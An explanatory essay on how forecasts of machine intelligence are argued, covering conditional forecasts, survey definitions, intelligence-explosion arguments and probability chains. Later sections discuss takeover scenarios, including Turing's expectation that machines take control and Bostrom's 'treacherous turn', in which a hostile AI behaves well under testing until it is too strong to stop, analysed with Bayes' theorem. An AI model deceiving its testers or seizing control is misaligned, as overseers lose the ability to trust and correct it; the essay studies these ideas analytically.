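# Assuming that machine intelligence is achievable, or doubting it: how forecasts are argued

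## What is being forecast, and the two ways of arguing about it

Machine intelligence means the ability of a machine to do the range of intellectual work that people do. Since the early days of electronic computers, people have predicted that it would arrive or denied that it ever would, and governments and investors now make plans that depend on who is right. The predictions are hard to compare because forecasters often have different machines in mind and sometimes are answering different questions.

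When Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, lectured on machine intelligence in 1951, he could either defend the claim that machines can think or assume it and ask what would follow. Writers on the subject still divide roughly this way. Some assume that people can build machine intelligence and work out the consequences. Others ask whether it is possible, and many of them argue that it won't come.

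A conditional forecast states what would happen, or when, if some assumption holds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is a recent example. It supposes that AI systems take over the research that produces AI systems, and asks whether years of progress could then shrink into months, what dangers that would bring and what governments should do about it. An unconditional forecast puts a probability on the event itself, without such an assumption. The paper also relies on an unconditional judgement that AI systems are on track to automate most of this research within a few years. A reader can accept the paper's account of the consequences and still reject that timetable.

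People who argue that machine intelligence won't come offer very different amounts of support. An impossibility argument goes from stated premises to the conclusion that nobody can build it, so a critic can check each step. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that nobody can construct a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass alone, and the proof shows why. In an argument from incredulity, someone concludes that a thing won't happen because they can't imagine how it could. An example is concluding that the eye didn't evolve by small steps because you can't picture how it could have. Someone who says "a machine could never do that" may be stating the conclusion of a proof or may have no further argument.

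### Four questions

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running four questions together:

1. Could anyone build it in principle, or do logic and physics forbid it?
2. Could people build it in practice, with the knowledge, materials and money they could ever bring together?
3. When will they?
4. What would follow if they did?

Feasibility, as a general term, covers both principle and practice. A thing is feasible if people can build it at all, at whatever date. A perpetual-motion machine is impossible in principle, while a bridge across the Atlantic breaks no law of physics but will never be built in practice.

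When a pollster asks researchers these questions separately, their answers to one don't reliably indicate their answers to the others. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The pollsters defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Only 3.9% (four people) thought that nobody could build it, but 52.4% thought that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. On timing, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. If everyone answered the questions about both breakthroughs and timing, at least 18% must believe both that AGI is here or less than five years off and that it takes a fundamental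 breakthrough. Those beliefs are consistent if they expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is far too small to represent the field, but it shows why a person's belief that AGI needs a breakthrough is a poor guide to whether they think it is feasible, or even when they expect it.

Questions about consequences also get mixed up with questions about dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and what it might do. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that they did not know when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their single most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians (the years by which they gave even odds of AGI) were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median if the probability peaks early and then trails off over many decades.

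### Capability, deployment and social change

The question of "when" needs to be divided further. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products and ways of working. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states.

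They illustrate the point with a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". These forecasts may be compatible, because both would be right if a capable system existed in 2030 and then took fifteen years to spread through the economy. Delays of that length have precedents. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. They also caution against assuming that AI will be as slow, since software needs no rewired factories and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

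One person can hold both kinds of forecast. In his blog post *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He also gives even odds that what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between that AI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs, will last less than ten years. Medians don't strictly add, but together the estimates put the end of that gap at about 2044, so he could truthfully give either date for when AI will take over office work.

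### The targets

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about two targets since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the exact wording. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases the researchers told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." So both targets belong to the capability stage, and nobody has to buy the machines. (Feasibility has a date attached here: respondents estimate the year by which the machines *become* feasible.)

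Only the HLMI question was conditional on human scientific activity continuing without major negative disruption. A respondent who fears that a war will halt research for decades can therefore still give an early date.

Jobs consist of tasks, so the two targets should be reached at about the same time. According to the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, originally meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation. Yet in the newest round, respondents gave even odds of reaching one target by 2042 and the other by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the survey team assigns questions at random, so the gap is more likely to come from the wording of the questions, or from what came just before them, than from differences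 between the groups who answered.

Even careful readers confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models generated most of their prose, define HLMI as AI able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and put online in 2025. Sarma and colleagues later apply this definition to the results of Grace and colleagues, who had asked about something much harder, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption.

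The term "AGI" is worse because it has no agreed definition, so what a forecast of AGI means depends on the forecaster's definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the definition used by the forecasting website Metaculus as too strict, because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and also too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

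The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the more careful definitions of AGI. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is neither strictly harder nor strictly easier to meet than HLMI. A system that could not do physical work and cost three times as much as a person could qualify as the institute's AGI but fall well short of HLMI. A machine that did everything better and more cheaply than people but never left the laboratory would count as HLMI but fail the institute's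 test, because nobody could buy it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the problem goes deeper than loose wording, because a claim that some system is AGI has no meaning until the speaker states a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. For example, no computer can be "a system that can solve any problem" if "any" includes problems that no algorithm can decide. If the speaker restricts the problems until some computer could qualify, what the claim means depends entirely on the restriction. Majumdar also offers an impossibility argument in the sense above. From stated premises, he argues that no computable procedure can correctly settle, for every system, whether it is AGI. This limits whether AGI can be certified but leaves open whether anyone can build it.

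Turing had made a simpler version of the complaint about vagueness decades earlier. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) remarked that if the meaning of "Can machines think?" depends on how people commonly use the words, then the way to answer it is a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a more definite one. But he was objecting to polls about the meaning of words, and a poll about dates is different once the pollster has defined the event being forecast.

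### What a doubter is doubting

With a target fixed, one identity keeps feasibility and timing apart. For any year $T$,

$$P(\text{built by } T) = P(\text{feasible}) \times P(\text{built by } T \mid \text{feasible}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The identity holds because nobody can build an infeasible machine, so every future in which the machine exists by year $T$ is one in which it was feasible. If a forecaster is 90% sure that machine intelligence is feasible, and thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it is feasible, then her probability that it arrives by 2050 is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

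Suppose two doubters think 0.45 is too high. One argues against feasibility and lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.3. The other accepts feasibility but expects slow progress, and lowers the chance of arrival by 2050, given feasibility, from 0.5 to 0.2. The table extends the original forecast and both revisions to 2100, using invented numbers.

| Forecaster | P(feasible) | By 2050, if feasible | By 2050 | By 2100, if feasible | By 2100 |
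|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Doubts feasibility | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Doubts timing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

For 2050 the doubters look like allies, at 0.15 and 0.18. By 2100 they are far apart, and the one who expects slow progress has ended up close to the original forecaster. Doubt about feasibility puts a ceiling on the forecast for every date, however distant. Doubt about timing only delays the rise. (A single argument can do both, of course, if it suggests that the problem is very hard and perhaps insoluble.)

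Someone who finds a deep flaw in today's AI methods has an argument only about timing, unless he can also show that every other method shares the flaw. A long wait is also weaker evidence against feasibility than one might expect. If machine intelligence has not arrived by 2050, the original forecaster, who gave that arrival a probability of 0.45, should lower her probability of feasibility from 0.9 to $(0.9 - 0.45)/(1 - 0.45)$, or about 0.82. The drop is small because she already thought a late arrival quite likely.

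The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May 2026, gave its forecast in two parts. The median expert put 80% on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional probability of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ by 2050, which is only rough because these are medians of separate answers. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the date at about 2057. Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore leaves out the assumption and gives a date about seven years too early. The 80% covers both AGI arriving this century and the panel agreeing that it has, so an expert could give that figure while being almost certain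 that AGI is feasible.

### Putting numbers on the factors

Some forecasters take their numbers from the judgement of experienced people, individually or in surveys. Others use base rates, which are how often a given kind of event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Choosing the reference class is usually the hard part. Someone estimating whether a new restaurant will last five years could look at all restaurants, restaurants on that street or the owner's previous ventures, and may get three quite different answers. Forecasters face the same choice when they estimate how fast AI will spread. Sarma and colleagues point to electricity and its lag of two to four decades. Alexander starts from the personal computer, which by his reckoning took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, and then shortens the estimate because AI has so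 far spread faster.

Calibration is the standard check on forecast probabilities, whatever their source. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other percentages. The check requires many forecasts whose outcomes everyone accepts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Vague targets make the shortage worse because people can disagree about the outcome itself. In one poll, 22% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, while most of the others were still waiting for it. Such disagreement is presumably why the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict the panel's own future verdict.

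## Assuming that it can be built and working out what follows

Someone who argues conditionally starts by granting that people can build machine intelligence. She then has to specify what the machine costs to run, how fast it works, whether its owner can copy it, and what it is trying to do, because the consequences depend on these properties and "as able as a person" leaves them open. She works out what follows from these properties and notes which consequences need further assumptions about people, markets or physics.

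Suppose a machine can do the work of a good chemist and runs on ordinary computers. With enough computers, its owner could run a thousand copies to do the work of a thousand chemists. New drugs wouldn't necessarily arrive a thousand times faster, since chemists have to wait for experiments and a clinical trial takes years. Disputes about conditional forecasts are mostly about whether conclusions like this follow from the assumption.

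### Turing, Good and Chalmers

In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing spent most of his time arguing that people could build machines that learn from experience, much as a child does. Near the end, he asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines were a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences of building them.

Alan Turing expected opposition from the religious, and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do in keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect them to take control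 at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Some of Turing's conclusions follow almost directly from the machine he assumed. A computer has no natural lifespan, and machines that understand English can talk to one another. But they would outstrip people only if their learning didn't level off near the human standard. Even then they might not take control, because a machine that thinks better than its owner might have no aims that conflict with his, or no means of acting on them. Turing gets to control with a "therefore", without ruling out either possibility.

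I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism for the outstripping. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that later writers often date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Good thought that building one early was a condition of human survival, so he was hardly issuing a warning.)

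By definition, the machine designs better than people do. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that it can therefore also design something better than itself. It can design something more intelligent than the best that people can design, and since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper, makes this repetition explicit, with a first AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on.

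Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, wanted the argument in a form that would show opponents exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. Barring defeaters, someone will build AI before long.
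2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive within a somewhat longer period.

He calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is far more cautious than most writers on the subject had been. Only extension and amplification are conditional. The equivalence premise is the claim that machine intelligence is feasible, with a rough date added, and it needs its own supporting argument.

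A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented AI++, the conclusion would amount to little more than "there will be AI++ unless there isn't". He admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is still blurry in places. If the world can't generate enough electricity to train the next machine, readers will disagree about whether people had the capacity but were prevented from using it, or never had it.

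The extension premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same brain. A learning algorithm probably is, because its makers can improve it or train it for longer.

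For amplification everything rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and suppose, as he suggests at one point, that 100 times human intelligence would count as AI++. Then

$$1.1^n \geq 100 \quad\text{when}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.3,$$

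so 49 generations are enough. Now suppose that the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. The gains multiply out to

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21.$$

The machines never get more than about 21% beyond where they began, however many generations follow. Both series start with the same 10% gain, so nobody could tell which one was under way from seeing the first machine improve on itself.

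Two more objections concern what "intelligence" measures. The first is that steady proportional growth can look much less dramatic on another scale, such as a logarithmic one, so the argument needs a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. The second is that there may be no single quantity to measure. Chalmers answers the second objection by restating the argument without intelligence. The restated argument needs some capacity, such as programming ability, that helps create systems with more of it, and a link between that capacity and something people care about. The link matters because an explosion in programming ability might increase scientific ability without increasing wisdom.

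Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's working time, and the designers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. The series $2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots$ adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Chalmers acknowledges that physics forbids this. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how a conditional argument can extend an assumption beyond the evidence for it. The doubling rule fairly described a few decades of chips, but the conclusion requires it to hold forever.

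Good expected the machine to be built by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but his claim about what would follow is still untested, because nobody has yet built a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Slow progress therefore can't refute a conditional argument like his. Until someone builds the machine, events can't confirm the argument either, so readers can only check its reasoning.

### The same argument with measured quantities

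Recent versions of this argument start from data that Good lacked. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, assume that human-level AGI will arrive, whatever the year. They ask how AI might progress from there to superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. The paper identifies four routes: scaling up AGI, finding a new kind of AI, getting many AIs to work together, and having AI improve AI. It then considers what could slow or block each one.

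Part of their argument doesn't depend on AGI. They estimate that each year better chips give 1.5 times more computing power per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computing power. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If the trends hold for ten years, effective computing power grows by a factor of ten billion, enough to run more copies of each AI running today than there are people.

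The weak premise is that spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, so Genewein and colleagues drop it and keep only cheaper hardware and better algorithms. They round the combined effect down to a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of running a given AI workload. A job that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing today would then cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Whatever today's AI does only at great expense would become cheap, even if the best systems never improved. They conclude that some version of this is highly plausible, though they allow that their figures could be off by several orders of magnitude. They are much less sure about superintelligence. Feedback could in theory cause runaway growth, but they expect real systems to meet limits and growth to level off into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows at what point.

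Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put the conditional in their title, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The writers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Since a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, automating this research could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. The copies would help build better AI systems, which would increase the effective workforce again.

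Whether this runs away depends on a quantity they call the returns to research effort, written $r$. A simple model shows why. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the quality of AI software by $2^r$, that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. Then each doubling of quality takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last.

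| $r$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Progress slows |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | Progress speeds up |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | Progress speeds up sharply |

According to 董's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement cites central estimates of $r$, the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If companies fully automated the research and returns stayed in that range, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

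That conclusion depends on two conditions, and both are doubtful. Historical estimates of $r$ come from a period when people did the research and had ever more computers to run experiments on. Full automation also matters because if a tenth of the work has to stay at human speed, the whole can never go more than ten times faster, however fast machines do the rest. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, says the researchers consider the explosion uncertain and think hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could prevent it.

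A forecaster can also strengthen a conditional argument by assuming less than she believes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* supposes that the stock of chips stops growing on the day AI can do all AI research, and finds that better software alone could plausibly still make progress accelerate. Pointing out that chip factories take years to build therefore doesn't rebut the argument. A critic would have to show that the existing chips can't support enough experiments.

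More data may not settle whether progress will accelerate or plateau as automation increases. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree on this question and that their views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. Each side can therefore fit the same new figures into its own account. Chalmers's two series, which both begin with the same 10%, are a small example of this.

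### Chains and alternatives

A conditional argument with several steps is a chain, and its probability falls with each link. Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each, if they are independent, give

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Each step is likely and the conclusion is not. Alternatives work the other way. If three independent routes lead to the same outcome, and each has a probability of 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is

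$$1 - (1-0.3)^3 = 1 - 0.343 \approx 0.66.$$

An outcome can be likely even when no single route to it is. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternatives will succeed, and to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Participants preferred drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (probability 0.48) to drawing red once from a bag that was half red (0.50). They also preferred that single draw to getting red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (0.52).

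In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon declined to tell a detailed story of how superhuman machines would arrive, because every added detail makes a story less likely to be true. They looked instead for "convergent outcomes", which many different paths lead to. Eyes, for example, evolved many times in separate lineages. Faster hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets and progress in neuroscience might each bring machine intelligence closer, so a failure in one needn't stop it.

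This makes a forecast less fragile, but the figure of 0.66 depends on the routes being independent. Suppose there is an even chance of some obstacle that blocks all three, such as a world war or a lasting shortage of chips, and that each route has a 0.6 chance if the obstacle doesn't appear. Each route alone still has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^3) \approx 0.47$.

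A chain of steps is more probable when success at one step makes success at the others more likely. If the five steps at 0.8 either all succeed or all fail, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8, rather than the 0.33 it would be if they were independent. More realistically, the dependence is partial, and if the first step has a probability of 0.8 and each later step has 0.95 once the earlier ones have succeeded, the probability of the chain is $0.8 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.65$. Most arguments about the future combine alternatives with chains. Muehlhauser and Salamon's routes to machine intelligence are alternatives, but everything they expect after it arrives depends on a chain of further steps.

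### What a date and a plot add

*AI 2027* is at the opposite extreme from a bare conditional such as "if AI automates AI research, progress could become very fast". It describes a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up software progress by half in early 2026, China steals the leading American company's model in 2027, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. Taken as a single prediction, the scenario is almost certainly false, as any story with so many parts would be.

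In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who helped write the scenario, explains that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. They tried to choose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as the speed of progress and whether the AI would share human goals, and then filled in specifics that they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AI ends up with a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

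Choosing the most likely event at every point would also have produced a bad forecast. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month and be right 97% of the time. Over two years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is $1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 0.52$, so a story with no extraordinary events is more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events.

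A dated scenario is unlikely to come true as written, but critics can check its early entries against events. Writing one can also expose a gap that a general argument hides. Lifland's team wrote the second ending by supposing that things go well and asking how. They tried to give people a long time to solve the problem of controlling the AI, but couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic to them. This is useful to know, but it is weak evidence that no such path exists. Concluding that from four or five people's failure to imagine one is an argument from incredulity, even when those people are pessimists about AI rather than doubters.

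### A sceptic's chain

Sceptics can also misuse chains. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that AGI would require ten things to go right, and multiplied the probabilities of each. By transformative AGI they meant something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They pointed out that even a superhuman system would miss this demanding target if it were expensive.

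| Necessary step by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for a human's work | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
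| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The arithmetic is right, and each figure is presented as conditional on the steps before it, so the steps aren't wrongly treated as independent. The objection is that people find such conditional probabilities very hard to judge. Estimating the chance of cheap robots in this table means picturing a world that already has AGI that learns faster than people and works for under $25 an hour. Such a world has an enormous supply of cheap engineers and a huge financial reason to build robots for them to control. The chance of mass-produced robots by 2043 may be higher than 60% in that world, and the same goes for the 46% given for chips and power. Someone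 who judges each step from the world of 2023 will give figures that are too low for every step after the first few, and multiplying them compounds the error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 forecast by the journalist Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. A candidate who survives the first three stages has turned out stronger than Silver thought, so his chances at the fourth should go up.

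As of late 2026, opinion on the algorithms step remains split. About half the researchers in the Cybernews poll still expected AGI to need a fundamental breakthrough, but AI now does work that few people would have given it in 2023. GovAI's summary of the intelligence explosion paper cites Anthropic's figure that, by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision. On cost, Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year. That makes the 16% estimate for this step look low, although these are prices for what AI can already do, and a system that could do everything might need much more computing. The learning step is harder to score. A company can upgrade one model and give every copy the new skill at once, but an AI still can't pick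 up an unfamiliar job over a few weeks as reliably as a new employee does.

Even if the first three steps are treated as certain, the product of the other seven is only 10.4%. Most of the remaining disagreement with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is therefore about robots, factories and politics, where progress in software is only indirect evidence. Raising the probabilities for robots and chips to 90% each, on the grounds that AGI would help build them, brings the total to about 31%. The original 0.4% depends on pessimism at many steps at once, though a reader who checks the table line by line may find no single estimate outrageous.

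### When the "if" disappears

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thinks the trouble with conditional forecasts starts before any arithmetic. His paper *If and Then* (2007) is about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but one of its examples is that if machines gain ever greater agency, then we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. Such a sentence begins with a mere possibility and ends with a demand on people now. By the end, the "if" has been forgotten, and an imagined future takes priority over the present. Nordmann calls this the foreshortening of the conditional.

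In his clearest example, it is fair to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder. But accusing anyone who doubts such research today of being complicit in murder is unfair, because it assumes the cure already exists.

It is a mistake to read a high $P(\text{consequence} \mid \text{machine})$ as a high $P(\text{consequence})$. Turing's wording, at least, avoids this, since he wrote conditionally that we "should have to expect" the machines to take control. Later retellings are often less careful. For example, the headline of 董's article is that a year's AI progress may in future take only five weeks. It omits the two conditions given in the article, full automation and constant returns to research.

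One can accept all this and still make conditional arguments, as long as one states the condition explicitly and separately estimates how likely it is. Nordmann goes further in his second complaint, arguing that ethical concern is scarce and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies already changing their lives.

Attention is limited, but the complaint assumes that one can tell which futures are incredible without examining them, and examining them takes some speculation. It also leaves out the stakes. People insure their houses against fire, though a fire is improbable in any given year, without feeling that they are neglecting a leaking tap. Even a small probability of a sufficiently bad outcome can justify some preparation. And if ethicists wait until a technology causes problems, they may be too late to influence the important decisions.

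In a footnote about climate change, Nordmann offers a better test than credibility. He does not object to the claim that if warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within decades, because it led people to investigate whether the trend would continue and what they could do about it. A conditional deserves attention when it leads people to examine present evidence about whether its premise is true. By that standard, the case for thinking about automated AI research is much better than it was in 2007, when the premise was a thought experiment, because companies now publish figures on how much of the work their systems do, flawed and self-interested as these may be. Speculation about what a superintelligence might do with whole planets does less well on this test. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody can assume a superintelligence would be able to cure ageing or upload human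 brains.

The philosopher Grunwald takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technology, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would classify it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. People could then use a scenario to decide what to investigate, but they could not derive a duty directly from it.

### Assumptions that absorb the evidence

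In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher worries about what happens once someone assumes a sufficiently clever machine. He draws a comparison from the philosophy of religion. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. Atheists infer that it probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems so.

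Danaher finds the same move in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which fills the gap that Turing left. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources that people need. He also argues that we couldn't make such a machine safe by testing it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well, because a hostile machine would understand the test and behave well until it was too strong to stop. He calls this the treacherous turn. Again, we can't infer that the machine is harmless from how it behaves, because it is so much cleverer than we are.

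Danaher argues that the consequences may be far-reaching if no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence of safety. They might reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give further reason to share his alarm. Danaher is sympathetic to concerns about AI and doesn't claim that the comparison refutes them. He wants people to settle what someone must show before claiming that something is possible, or probable, for a superintelligence.

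Bayes' theorem helps to separate the reasonable part of Bostrom's answer from the part that should worry people. Let $h$ be the probability that the machine is hostile before the test, and $q$ the probability that a hostile machine passes. Assume that a harmless one always passes. Then

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{hq}{hq + (1-h)}.$$

Suppose the probability that a machine is hostile is $h = 0.2$ before a test that a non-hostile machine always passes. If a hostile machine hides its aims poorly and passes with probability $q = 0.1$, a pass lowers the probability of hostility from 20% to about 2%. With $q = 0.5$ it falls to 11%, and with $q = 1$ it stays at 20%, so the test provides no information. Bostrom is right that behaviour is poor evidence when the subject knows it is being watched and has a reason to pass.

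But the comparison with God fails because people can investigate $q$ and try to reduce it. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary use. They can examine a machine's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and they can run it again from exactly the same state. Turing had already imagined a mechanic who could return the machine to an earlier position so that the schoolmaster could repeat the lesson. Nobody can reset a deity or a job applicant in this way. Danaher's complaint applies fully only to someone who sets $q = 1$ for every test that anyone could devise. That person's conclusion would depend entirely on the assumption of intelligence, and no experiment could count against it.

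### When a conditional is a reason to act

A conditional says what to prepare for, and an estimate of its "if" says whether the preparation is worth paying for. Preparing makes sense when

$$p \times L > c,$$

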